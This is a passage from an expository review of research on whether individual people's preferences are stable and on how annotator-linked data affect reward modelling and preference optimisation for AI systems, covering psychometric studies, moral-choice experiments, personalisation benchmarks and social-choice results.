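In the Berlin data on nine cognitive tests, after long-term trends were removed, two directions varied mainly between people, four mainly within them, and three about equally at both levels. General intelligence had the highest score, 0.31, meaning it varied about twice as much between people as within them. A contrast between fast work with numbers and fast work with words had the lowest score, −0.54. This contrast appeared when a person was better at one and worse at the other on a particular day.

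The number of people matters more here than the number of occasions. In the paper's simulations, 25 occasions were nearly as good as longer series, while quadrupling the number of people roughly halved the standard error. The standard method averages everyone's within-person covariances, so it can classify a direction as ergodic even if that average describes nobody. It also compares only the size of the variation, so a high or low score can belong to a direction that explains very little.

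### A personality model with shared and personal parts

In *Idiographic Personality Gaussian Process for Psychological Assessment*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2024) combined a structure that everyone shares with a deviation for each person. They asked 93 students to answer 30 personality questions up to six times a day for three weeks, and collected 8,770 assessments, or about 94 per student.

The model assumes that a person's answers are connected through the Big Five personality dimensions, plus one further dimension specific to that person. Its covariance between questions for person $i$ is

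$$K_i = W^{\top}W + w_i^{\top}w_i + \operatorname{diag}(v)$$

where $W$ holds the shared loadings, $w_i$ holds person $i$'s own loadings, and $v$ is variation specific to each question. Chen and colleagues estimated $W$ from a separate survey of 5,347 people and kept it fixed. Another part of the model lets each person's states change smoothly over time, faster for some people than for others.

The combined model predicted 41.7% of the students' answers correctly, compared with 40.3% for a version with only the shared structure. The paper also reports a Bayes factor of $e^{10{,}600}$ in favour of the combined model, which is the ratio of the probabilities the two models give the data. The ratio is so large because it multiplies across about 263,000 answers, each of which the combined model made only about 4% more probable on average. These figures also come from the data used to fit the models.

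The results on held-out data are better evidence. The combined model was better at forecasting the last five days of answers. It was also better at predicting answers about one trait from answers about the other four, except for slightly lower accuracy on extraversion. The Bayes factors were $e^{43}$ and $e^{716}$, both still strongly in its favour.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the best approach lies between a single structure for everyone and a completely separate one for each person. Their student data support only half of this, because they did not test a purely personal model on those data. They did test one in a simulation with 10 people and 30 occasions:

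| Model | Correct predictions of new answers | Distance from the true structure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared structure only | 79.0% | 0.257 |
| Personal structure only | 91.6% | 0.530 |
| Both | 94.2% | 0.128 |

The combined model did best, as expected, because the simulated people had both shared and personal structure. The purely personal model predicted answers much better than the shared one, but its estimate of how the answers were connected was twice as far from the truth as the shared model's. So a model can predict a person's answers well and still describe the structure behind them badly.

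### A choice model for one person

None of these models deals with choices between two answers, but the same ideas can be combined with the Bradley-Terry model. What follows is an illustration, not an established method. Suppose a few features, such as detail and chattiness, describe each answer, and let $\Delta_k$ be the amount of feature $k$ in answer $A$ minus the amount in $B$. On occasion $t$, person $u$ chooses $A$ with probability

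$$P_{u,t}(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{u,t,k}\,\Delta_k\Big)$$

and the weights move around that person's own mean:

$$w_{u,t,k} = \mu_{u,k} + \phi_{u,k}\,\big(w_{u,t-1,k} - \mu_{u,k}\big) + \varepsilon_{u,t,k}, \qquad \varepsilon_{u,t,k} \sim \mathcal N(0,\ s_{u,k}^2)$$

The mean $\mu_{u,k}$ is how much the person usually values feature $k$. The carry-over $\phi_{u,k}$ is the share of any departure from the mean that remains on the next occasion, and $s_{u,k}$ is the typical size of new departures. The logistic curve lets choices vary even when the weights stay the same.

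Suppose Ana's usual weight on detail is 1, so she chooses the answer with one more unit of detail 73% of the time. On a hurried Monday her weight falls to −1, and she chooses that answer 27% of the time. If her carry-over is 0.5 a day and nothing else happens, her weight will be 0 on Tuesday and 0.5 on Wednesday. With a carry-over close to 1, the change would last for weeks. If it were exactly 1, her weight would wander without returning to any mean, and she would have no usual preference to estimate.

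If $s$ is zero and the weights start at their means, each person's weights stay fixed. The result is a personalised reward model, whose scores depend on which person is judging. If everyone also has the same means, it becomes a pooled model with a linear reward.

A model with fixed weights can misdescribe a person just as a pooled model misdescribes a group. Suppose Ana's reward difference between two answers averages 1 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2. A fixed model fitted to all her choices between them would estimate the difference at about 0.61, as would a pooled model fitted to a group whose members varied in the same way. It would predict how often she chooses each answer in the long run, but understate the strength of her preference on most days.

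With only one judgement per session, a preference that changes afresh every day looks almost the same as ordinary inconsistency. Several judgements per session make the two easier to distinguish, because a change in the person's weights affects every judgement in that session. Suppose Ana's weight on detail has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across sessions, and every pair differs by one unit of detail. The correlation between two of her choices in the same session is then about 0.16. For an estimate of that correlation to be twice its standard error, she would need to make two judgements in each of about 150 sessions, or ten judgements in each of about 15. Either design would show that her taste for detail varies, but not how long the changes last. Estimating that would also require sessions close enough together for a change in one to last into the next.

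### Data needs compared with a preference dataset

Public preference datasets contain much less data per person than the datasets psychologists use. In PRISM, one such dataset, 1,500 people gave 68,371 ratings of AI answers.

| Data | People | Amount per person | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods (Bhattacharya) | 40 | Median of 113 reports | About 30 days |
| Personality (Chen and colleagues) | 93 | About 94 assessments of 30 questions | Three weeks |
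| Cognitive tests (*Ergodic Subspace Analysis*) | 101 | About 100 sessions | 197 days on average |
| Ratings of AI answers (PRISM) | 1,500 | About 46 ratings | Not spread over months |

Chen and colleagues had about 60 times as many answers per person as PRISM has ratings. If a person made 46 choices between pairs that differed by one unit of a single feature, and gave that feature a fixed weight of 1, the estimated weight would have a standard error of about 0.33 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.65. That is enough to tell that the person likes the feature, but not how much. Ratings probably carry somewhat more information than choices, but real responses also differ in many features at once.

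More ratings from the same few sittings would narrow that interval but would not show whether the person's taste is stable. Testing stability would require ratings spread over time. PRISM's 1,500 people are more useful for estimating how much tastes differ across a population.

Professional annotators may be a better source of data. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine answers to each of two prompts produced 72 comparisons, which is more than the number of ratings from an average PRISM participant. Comparisons from one ranking are not independent, but contractors who work for months produce many rankings on many days. If a developer has kept each annotator's identity and the date of each judgement, it may already have enough data to try a model like this one.

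## Whether one person's preferences stay the same

A model of one person pools their choices across occasions, so it may not describe them on any particular day. Whether this matters depends on how often people change their answers when asked the same question again.

### The same question on several days

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, years of life to be gained, and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions, about two days apart, with 60 choices in each. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

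Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that participants would not recognise the repeats. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each. On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair.

That is a lot of inconsistency for the hardest pairs. Someone who chooses $A$ 80% of the time departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, but two of their answers will differ 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). Someone who tossed a coin would depart from their own most common answer only 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten answers, because one answer would usually come up more often by chance. A 20% departure rate is therefore more than halfway from perfect consistency to coin-tossing.

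*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier, smaller study, ran for up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of its two experiments analysed 52 people, who saw each repeated pair up to 20 times. They departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on three easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on three hard ones. Haste doesn't seem to explain these departures, since on one hard pair people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't.

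These repeated choices can also show whether a divided vote comes from people who waver or from people who disagree. On that hard pair, 53% of all choices went to one patient. If everybody had wavered in that proportion, people would have given their own most common answer about 60% of the time, but they gave it 86% of the time. The mean and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report imply that roughly 60% of the variance in these choices was between people and 40% within them. The nearly even split therefore came mainly from people who favored different patients, although many of them also wavered.

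There is much less evidence about AI answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. One would expect this rate if each person chose their favourite 80% of the time. The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight, but with so few comparisons, chance could explain the difference. Some of the changes may also have been to "about the same", which the researchers did not count as agreement.

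### Do the reasons behind the choices change?

Someone can change an answer without changing what they care about, so Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session. They compared the predictions of each person's models on 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12), but most of the disagreement was already there between sessions a few days apart.

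Much of that disagreement is probably sampling error, since 60 choices is a small sample for estimating how someone weighs several features. Boerstler and colleagues checked this in their own data by simulating people who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of these simulated people agreed on about 88% of pairs, compared with about 80% for real people. So more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could arise even if the person never changed.

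Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median twice, by how stable their answers were and by how stable their session models were.

| Answers | Session models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
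| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, with changing weights |

Keswani and colleagues measured changing weights by adding up the changes from one session to the next, a total that can only grow. Its correlation of 0.74 with the session number for the group in the last row is therefore not good evidence of a steady drift.

The simpler choices of the first two groups also have two possible explanations. People may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and stopped reading the other features. Keswani and colleagues think a developer should follow the change in the first case and perhaps ignore it in the second, but they say a developer cannot tell from choices alone which case it is.

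### Harder people to predict

Prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points more common in the least stable group than in the most stable one. The gap was 16 points for neural networks fitted to each person separately and 5 points for one model fitted to half of everyone's choices.

The pooled model made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups, but this may not be due to pooling, because the pooled model was also a different kind of model. It was a fine-tuned version of GPT-2, an early language model, and read the differences between patients as text. The individual networks were small, worked from numbers, and each trained on 80% of one person's choices. To isolate the effect of pooling, the researchers would have had to fit the same kind of network to the pooled choices and to each person's choices.

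Some of the extra error in the least stable group is unavoidable. If a person chooses $A$ 80% of the time, even a model with exactly that probability will mispredict one choice in five. Something about these people also seemed to change slowly. Their error rate rose with the number of choices since training, whereas randomness alone would have kept it flat. The rise was significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session. For models trained on the first session, the paper's regression implies a rise of roughly 4 percentage points between the tenth later choice and the 240th.

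### Four causes of a changed answer

When a person answers the same question differently the second time, the change may be a random error, such as a slip or a momentary fluctuation around a preference that stays the same. It may also come from a passing state. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that hunger and arousal affect how impatient people are and how they judge risks. The person may have changed in a lasting way, through aging or taking on a new role. Or they may never have had a settled preference, and answered only because someone asked.

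When a person's answers vary over time, how a developer should respond depends on the cause. Averaging more answers helps if the variation is random error. After a lasting change in preference, averaging mixes the outdated preference with the current one. If the person's answers vary with a temporary state, the best answer depends on that state. If the person has no settled preference, there may be nothing to estimate.

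The timing of repeated answers can help tell the causes apart. In the first three rows of this table, a person chooses $A$ 80% of the time over a long study. The passing state fully determines the choice on a given day, and the lasting change happens once, four-fifths of the way through. In the last row, the person chooses at random, with equal odds for each option.

| Cause | Agreement within a session | Agreement between first and last sessions | Other data that would help |
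|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 68% | 68% | Many repeats, including easy pairs |
| Passing state | 100% | 68% | Mood, tiredness and time of day at each session |
| Lasting change | 100% | 0% | Sessions over months, with dates of life events |
| No settled preference | 50% | 50% | Reworded questions, reversed order, a "no opinion" option |

People will usually show a mixture of these causes. The time-varying choice model in the previous section can represent the first three. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so their data, which are public, could help separate random error from a passing state, although their stability figure combines answers from the same session with answers from different ones.

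The last row is the hardest to identify. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose a different one each time without having changed their mind. The Bradley-Terry model assigns a reward difference of zero to both an indifferent person and a person with no settled preference. One possible test is to improve one option slightly. An indifferent person should then prefer it, whereas someone who doesn't know how to weigh the two options may keep wavering.

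Asking people repeatedly can also create the stability it is meant to measure. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. Someone who makes up an answer in the first session may therefore sincerely prefer it by the fifth.

### What happened when researchers filtered the raters

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* tries to identify such causes in existing data. Among 683 cases where a PRISM participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about 20%. The researchers then classified the 44 of these in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

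These counts only suggest how common each cause is, because the researchers inferred the causes largely from the content. They reasoned that a routine greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference, so someone annoyed by the third identical greeting would fall into the same category as someone who clicked at random.

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers needed another measure of consistency:

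$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one theme}}{\text{variance expected for a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

The measure captures how uniformly a person rates prompts on a theme, which is only loosely related to whether they would give the same answer again. A rater who scores every prompt about weapons near 90 counts as consistent if their other ratings vary widely. Someone whose scores for those prompts range from 20 to 95 may count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same scores next month.

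The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with using all raters, keeping only the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, and keeping only the less consistent half changed 11. The more consistent half gave scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering out the others removed many of the more lenient judgements. The less consistent raters may have been careless, or they may have drawn finer distinctions between prompts.

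The 18.6% figure is good evidence that a small panel's labels depend on who is on it, but weak evidence of how often people change their minds. The paper leaves open whether this kind of filtering would produce a better reward model.

Another test in the same paper bears more directly on whether people's preferences are unsettled. When the same person rated two wordings of essentially the same harmful request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the other. But the test used only three pairs of prompts, and small differences in meaning may account for some of the gaps.

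### Preferences over months of use

Two weeks is too short to see most lasting changes. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks for *HorizonBench*. Before each planned new experience, participants rated six preferences that it might affect, and they rated them again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

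Some of those ratings would probably have changed without any event, because people's answers vary when they are asked the same question again. The questions were also about everyday matters such as food, planning and work, rather than AI answers. In PRISM-X, a follow-up to PRISM, stated preferences about AI remained stable over two years. These findings can both be true, because people may change a good deal in some respects while their general wishes for an assistant stay the same.

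Li and colleagues used their survey to build a benchmark of 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with a six-month history of conversations with an assistant. In one example, a woman likes philosophical discussion in the Socratic style, then becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job without saying that her preference has changed. The tested model has to choose which of five replies she would now like best, and one of the five fits her old preference.

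All 25 models tested chose the outdated option more often than if their errors had been spread evenly among the wrong options, and all were less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would score 20%, but Li and colleagues had kept only questions that five other models got wrong without the conversation history, so the obvious guess is likely to be wrong. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points, so they had evidently struggled to infer the change, not just to find the relevant conversation.

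Other benchmarks test related skills. Li and colleagues report that PERMA uses preferences that emerge through events, Memora uses repeated updates to a memory, and STALE uses information that later events implicitly make out of date. None of them includes the old preference among the answer choices or uses longitudinal data from people to set how often preferences change.

In HorizonBench, a program generated the users and determined how each event would affect them, and the correct answers follow from those effects. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic questions. If most events leave most preferences unchanged, as the survey suggests, an assistant that revised its view of someone's preferences after every event would often be wrong. It would usually do better to ask the person whether their preferences had changed.

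### If a person is a mixture, why stop at persons?

One objection to a pooled model is that its reward differences fit nobody in the group. The same objection seems to apply to a model of Ana that fits her on no particular day. If the remedy for the first problem is a model of each person, the remedy for the second should be a model of each moment, but Ana makes too few choices in a single moment to fit one. And if averaging over Ana's moments is acceptable, it is not obvious why averaging over Ana and Ben is worse.

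Philosophers have a version of this problem that does not depend on data. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, considers the view that a person's identity over time consists in continuities such as those of memory, intention and character. On this view, these continuities come in degrees, like the connections between periods of a nation's history, and we can describe a life as a series of successive selves. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, applies the idea to decisions that may change a person's values, such as whether to adopt a child. He treats himself as a collective of selves with different values and proposes giving each self's values a weight and adding them up, which is also a form of pooling.

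One reply appeals to consent. Ana can tell an assistant to keep its answers short even on days when she asks for more, and she can withdraw the instruction tomorrow. Ben has no such authority over her. One of Parfit's examples challenges this reply. A young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants, and he can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever loses his ideals and asks her to consent. When he does ask, years later, Parfit thinks she might reasonably regard her promise as one made to his earlier self, from which the older man cannot release her.

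The example weakens the reply when someone's character changes deeply, but does little to weaken it when someone merely wants a longer answer than they did yesterday. For reward models, a more important limitation seems to be that groups can consent too, for instance by agreeing to follow a vote. Consent therefore permits some pooling across people, and it doesn't automatically permit a developer to average everything Ana has ever chosen.

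Responsibility is another reason to treat the whole person, rather than the person at one moment, as the unit. If Ana makes a hasty choice on Monday, she has to live with it on Friday, and others can hold her to account for it. But a gain to Ana does not compensate Ben for a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* describes the related objection that some moral theories ignore the separateness of persons. Parfit replies that responsibility may come in degrees. If a convict is only weakly connected psychologically to the person who committed the crime long ago, perhaps he deserves less punishment.

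Steuwer (2020), in *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters*, accepts much of Parfit's account of identity but denies that it makes persons less important to morality. He imagines learning that he will develop Alzheimer's disease and that someone will then torture him. His future self would share few of his memories or plans, yet he thinks the prospect should horrify him just as much as if he were going to stay healthy. He also describes replies by Christine Korsgaard and David Brink, who argue that agency unifies a person. On their view, people have to act as single agents over time, and dividing them into stages would create many overlapping agents.

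Consent and responsibility are moral reasons, so measuring how much Ana's preferences vary could not by itself refute them. The remaining reply is the empirical claim that one person's preferences at different times are more alike than the preferences of different people. If so, averaging over Ana's choices distorts less than averaging over everyone's.

The available evidence suggests that one person's preferences at different times are only somewhat more alike than the preferences of different people. In Boerstler's data, models fit to different sessions from the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, and models fit to different people agreed on about 74%. The true gap is probably wider, because each session model was fit to at most 60 choices, while the models of different people were fit to all of each person's sessions.

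*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an even weaker resemblance between psychological profiles inferred from the same person's writing in different contexts. Differences within people accounted for 72% to 74% of the variance. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) points out that this figure includes measurement noise, so people's actual states may vary less. Even without correcting for this noise, two profiles of the same person are somewhat more alike than profiles of two different people, with an average squared difference about 27% smaller.

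This reply is empirical, so it can succeed for some preferences and fail for others. If everyone tires of flattery between January and December, Ana's taste for flattery in December is closer to Ben's that month than to her own in January. A model fit to many people's preferences in one month would then describe her taste for flattery better than a model fit to her own preferences across the year.

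## Which questions need data linked to individuals

A developer that records who made each judgement can fit a model to each annotator, but it may not need to. Some questions about a group's preferences have the same answer regardless of who cast which vote, while others can't be answered with any number of anonymous votes.

The statistical term for this distinction is identification. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines it for reward learning. A model of how people choose is identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of its choices contains enough information to recover the reward function, or one that leads to the same behaviour. Linked data show which judgements came from the same person. By the standard of identifiability, a question requires them if two groups could produce identical anonymous votes even though the correct answer differs between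 them. Collecting more anonymous votes wouldn't help, because they are equally probable in both groups.

Judgements can be linked to individuals without recording names. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses a non-identifying code for each rater and calls this a small extra requirement. But preference datasets typically don't keep such codes, according to *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026).

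| Goal | Data that suffice | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what share of people will choose an answer | One anonymous choice per person | Annotators represent the people in question |
| Find the answer most people prefer | One anonymous choice per person | Nobody wavers |
| Measure how much people differ | Two choices per person | The choices are independent, and the person has not changed in between |
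| Rank answers by average reward | Many choices per person | Each person follows the Bradley-Terry rule |
| Rank answers by average reward without linked data | One anonymous choice per person | Reward differences are spread symmetrically around their average |
| Give each user the answer they prefer | Many choices by that user | The user's preferences stay the same |
| Predict how one user will change | Choices by that user spread over time | The pattern of change continues |

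### Asking the same person twice

Suppose 60% of a group's choices go to answer $A$. Let $p$ be one person's own chance of choosing $A$, which has a mean of 0.6 across people and a variance of $v$. If that person answers twice, and the two answers are independent, they choose $A$ both times with probability $p^2$ and $B$ both times with probability $(1-p)^2$. Averaged over everyone, the chance that a person's two answers agree is

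$$\operatorname{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big] = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2 + 2v = 0.52 + 2v$$

If everyone chooses $A$ 60% of the time, $v$ is zero and people repeat their own choice 52% of the time, which is also how often they agree with a stranger. If 60% of people always choose $A$ and the rest never do, $v$ is 0.24 and people always repeat their choice. If half the group chooses $A$ 90% of the time and the other half 30%, $v$ is 0.09 and people repeat their choice 70% of the time. Single anonymous choices look the same in all three cases because each group chooses $A$ 60% of the time overall.

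Saravanan and colleagues prove in general that two different people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves, by exactly $2v$, whatever the overall split. They also prove that if two groups produce the same anonymous choices, any test based only on those choices will be wrong at least half the time for one of the groups.

Measuring $v$ for one question takes fairly few people. If 100 people answered it twice, the agreement rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to tell 52% from 70%. Making the two answers independent is harder. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will seem to have fixed preferences, and a change of mind between the two answers will look like wavering. The theorem assumes that neither happens.

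A forced choice can also hide indifference. If the votes split evenly, everyone may be wavering, half the group may always choose one answer and half the other, or everyone may think the answers equally good and pick one at random. Saravanan and colleagues show that repeated choices measure lasting disagreement, an option to abstain measures how many people have no preference, and distinguishing the three cases requires both. In their simulations, a rule that used only anonymous votes did little better than chance at deciding whether to average out a disagreement, personalise, or ask people for more information.

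### Shares and majorities

To predict what share of people will choose $A$, a developer needs only one anonymous choice from each person in a representative sample. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, comparison data encode these shares. A Bradley-Terry model can still get them wrong, for instance by predicting even splits when the votes form a cycle. A more flexible pooled model would correct that without linked data.

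Anonymous votes can't always show which answer most people prefer, because most choices can go to $A$ even when most people lean towards $B$. Suppose 60% of people choose $A$ 45% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 90% of the time. Then 63% of all choices go to $A$. Anonymous votes are enough only if each person always chooses the same answer, or if some other assumption rules out groups like this one.

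Two choices per person don't settle it either. If 60% of people chose $A$ 81% of the time and the rest chose it 36% of the time, the mean and variance of $p$ would be the same as before, but most people would lean towards $A$.

With three or more answers, a developer may want to know what share of people have each answer as their favourite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains that anonymous pairwise votes can't recover everyone's full rankings, but they put an upper limit on each share. Anyone whose favourite is $A$ prefers $A$ to every rival, so the share of people whose favourite is $A$ can't exceed $A$'s smallest vote share in any pairing.

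### Why average reward is the usual target

If one model has to serve everybody, its developer needs a way to combine people's rewards. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) argue for averaging them. They start from the fact that adding a constant to all of one person's rewards changes none of that person's choices, so a sensible rule should rank the answers the same way with or without the constant.

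Suppose Ana's rewards for $A$ and $B$ are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 0 and 1. A rule that maximises the lowest reward anyone receives picks $B$, because the lowest reward is 1 for $B$ and 0 for $A$. If 10 is added to both of Ben's rewards, the lowest rewards become 4 for $A$ and 1 for $B$, so the rule picks $A$, even though Ben would still make the same choices. The average reward is 1 higher for $A$ than for $B$ in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only rules that rank options by a weighted sum of people's rewards are unaffected by such additions. Equal weights are the natural choice because unequal ones need a special justification.

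The proof covers only rules that score an answer from people's rewards for that answer alone. The Borda count also passes the test, but it is outside the theorem because it compares each answer with the others. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) recommends another rule outside the theorem, which minimises the largest regret, meaning the most that any group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone. Added constants cancel out of that comparison. Average reward is therefore a reasonable target, but not the only coherent one.

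The answer also depends on what a unit of reward means. The Bradley-Terry rule measures rewards by how consistently people choose, so someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly counts for little in the average. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question.

### Why the standard method misses it

Standard direct preference optimisation treats the share of people who choose $A$ as if it came from the average reward difference. The actual share is an average of people's individual chances. Writing $\Delta_u$ for person $u$'s reward difference,

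$$\operatorname{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \neq \sigma\big(\operatorname{E}_u[\Delta_u]\big)$$

Ana's reward difference is 3 and Ben's is −1. The average of their choice probabilities is 0.61, but a reward difference of 1, their average, would give a probability of 0.73. The method fits the 0.61, so it infers a reward difference of 0.45 instead of 1.

Because the method ranks answers by Borda count, its result also depends on which answers the developer chose to compare. In one of Shirali's examples, two equally common types of people judge three answers. When the third answer makes up 2% of the sampled answers, the method's top-ranked answer is the one with the highest average reward. At 4%, the method ranks a different answer first, no matter how much data the developer collects.

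Shirali and colleagues looked for the same effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in the comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. They estimated rewards for whole groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, so these figures leave out any disagreement within a group.

No method can reliably find the best average reward from one anonymous choice per person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put everyone's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that each person follows the Bradley-Terry rule. They calculate that if someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite 99.3% of the time, any method will, for some groups, achieve at most about 39% of the best possible average reward, even with unlimited people.

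This is a worst case, and some methods guarantee that much. One is Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. The usual reward-model method can do far worse when the trained model must stay close to the starting model.

### What annotator data repair

With two judgements from each annotator, a developer can make an approximate correction. If $m$ is the average reward difference and $V$ is its variance across people, Shirali and colleagues use

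$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

where $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function. For Ana and Ben, $m$ is 1 and $V$ is 4, so the formula gives 0.55. The true share is 0.61, so the correction overshoots, but it is about half as far off as the uncorrected 0.73.

Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator in a broad class, which includes most practical methods, can reliably estimate $V$ from anonymous choices. Reliable estimation becomes possible when the data link two judgements by the same person, even if they are about different questions. The researchers train a model to predict how one person will answer two questions, then give it the same question twice. Annotators therefore never have to answer again a question they might remember, but the model has to generalise to the unusual case of two identical questions.

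If every type of person judges every pair, exact recovery is possible. One person's odds of choosing $A$ are $e^{\Delta_u}$, so multiplying everybody's odds gives

$$\frac{P(\text{everyone chooses } A)}{P(\text{everyone chooses } B)} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

Ana and Ben both choose $A$ 25.6% of the time and both choose $B$ 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4, or $e^2$, so their reward differences add up to 2 and have the correct average of 1. Fitting a loss only to unanimous judgements will therefore recover the average reward difference.

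However, it discards the other 71% of the data, and unanimity becomes rarer as the number of types grows. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that recovers the average must ignore every pair on which the types disagree. This limit applies only to methods that adjust the language model directly from the comparisons. A developer can use all the judgements by fitting a reward model to each type, averaging the models, and relabelling the data with the averaged model.

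In a test with Llama-3-8B, three simulated types of user preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. Fitting to unanimous labels raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation. But the researchers redrew the simulated judgements for each pair until all three types agreed, so the test measures the benefit of unanimous labels but not the effect of discarding the rest.

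Repeated choices by each person make it unnecessary to know anyone's type. Aiyer and Shao start from an identity for one person's reward difference:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

Since $p^k$ is the chance that a person chooses $A$ $k$ times in a row, a developer can estimate the group's average reward difference by counting how often people choose $A$ one, two, three or more times in a row. Each time the gap between two answers' average rewards halves, the developer needs only a roughly constant number of additional choices per person. No method can improve on that rate, because $d$ choices per person determine only the first $d$ moments of $p$, such as its mean and variance.

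The number can still be large. For three people with reward differences of 4, −1.5 and −1.5, the average favours $A$, but the sum has the wrong sign until it includes 14 terms. A randomised version reduces the burden by asking most people once or twice and a few people many times. In Aiyer and Shao's simulations, it needed between 1 and 2.24 choices per person on average. By comparison, users of Arena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers, had cast fewer than three votes each in a January 2024 dataset.

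### An assumption in place of linked data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) recover the ranking by average reward from single anonymous choices in *The Sign Estimator*, assuming that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average. If the average reward difference between two answers is zero, each person who favours $A$ by some amount has a counterpart who favours $B$ by the same amount, so the votes split evenly. If everyone's reward for $A$ then rises by the same amount, $A$ gets more than half the votes. The answer with the higher average reward therefore wins the majority of votes in each pair.

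The sign estimator uses only the direction of each vote. It chooses the reward function $r$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i} y_i \,\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x_i, A_i) - r(x_i, B_i)\big)$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the annotator chose $A_i$ and −1 if they chose $B_i$. In other words, it gets as many votes as possible the right way round and ignores by how much. The Bradley-Terry fit also tries to match the size of each vote share, and this gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

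The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers then fitted a linear reward to each simulated person and treated the average of these rewards as the true average. Compared with the standard fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63 to 41 degrees, or nearly 35%. Disagreement with the population's true ranking of the pairs fell from 12% to 8%.

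It also beat a method that used the simulated people's identities to sort them into two, three or five groups. Sorting was difficult with only five judgements per person, and three or five groups worked worse than two. This is evidence against only this particular way of using linked data.

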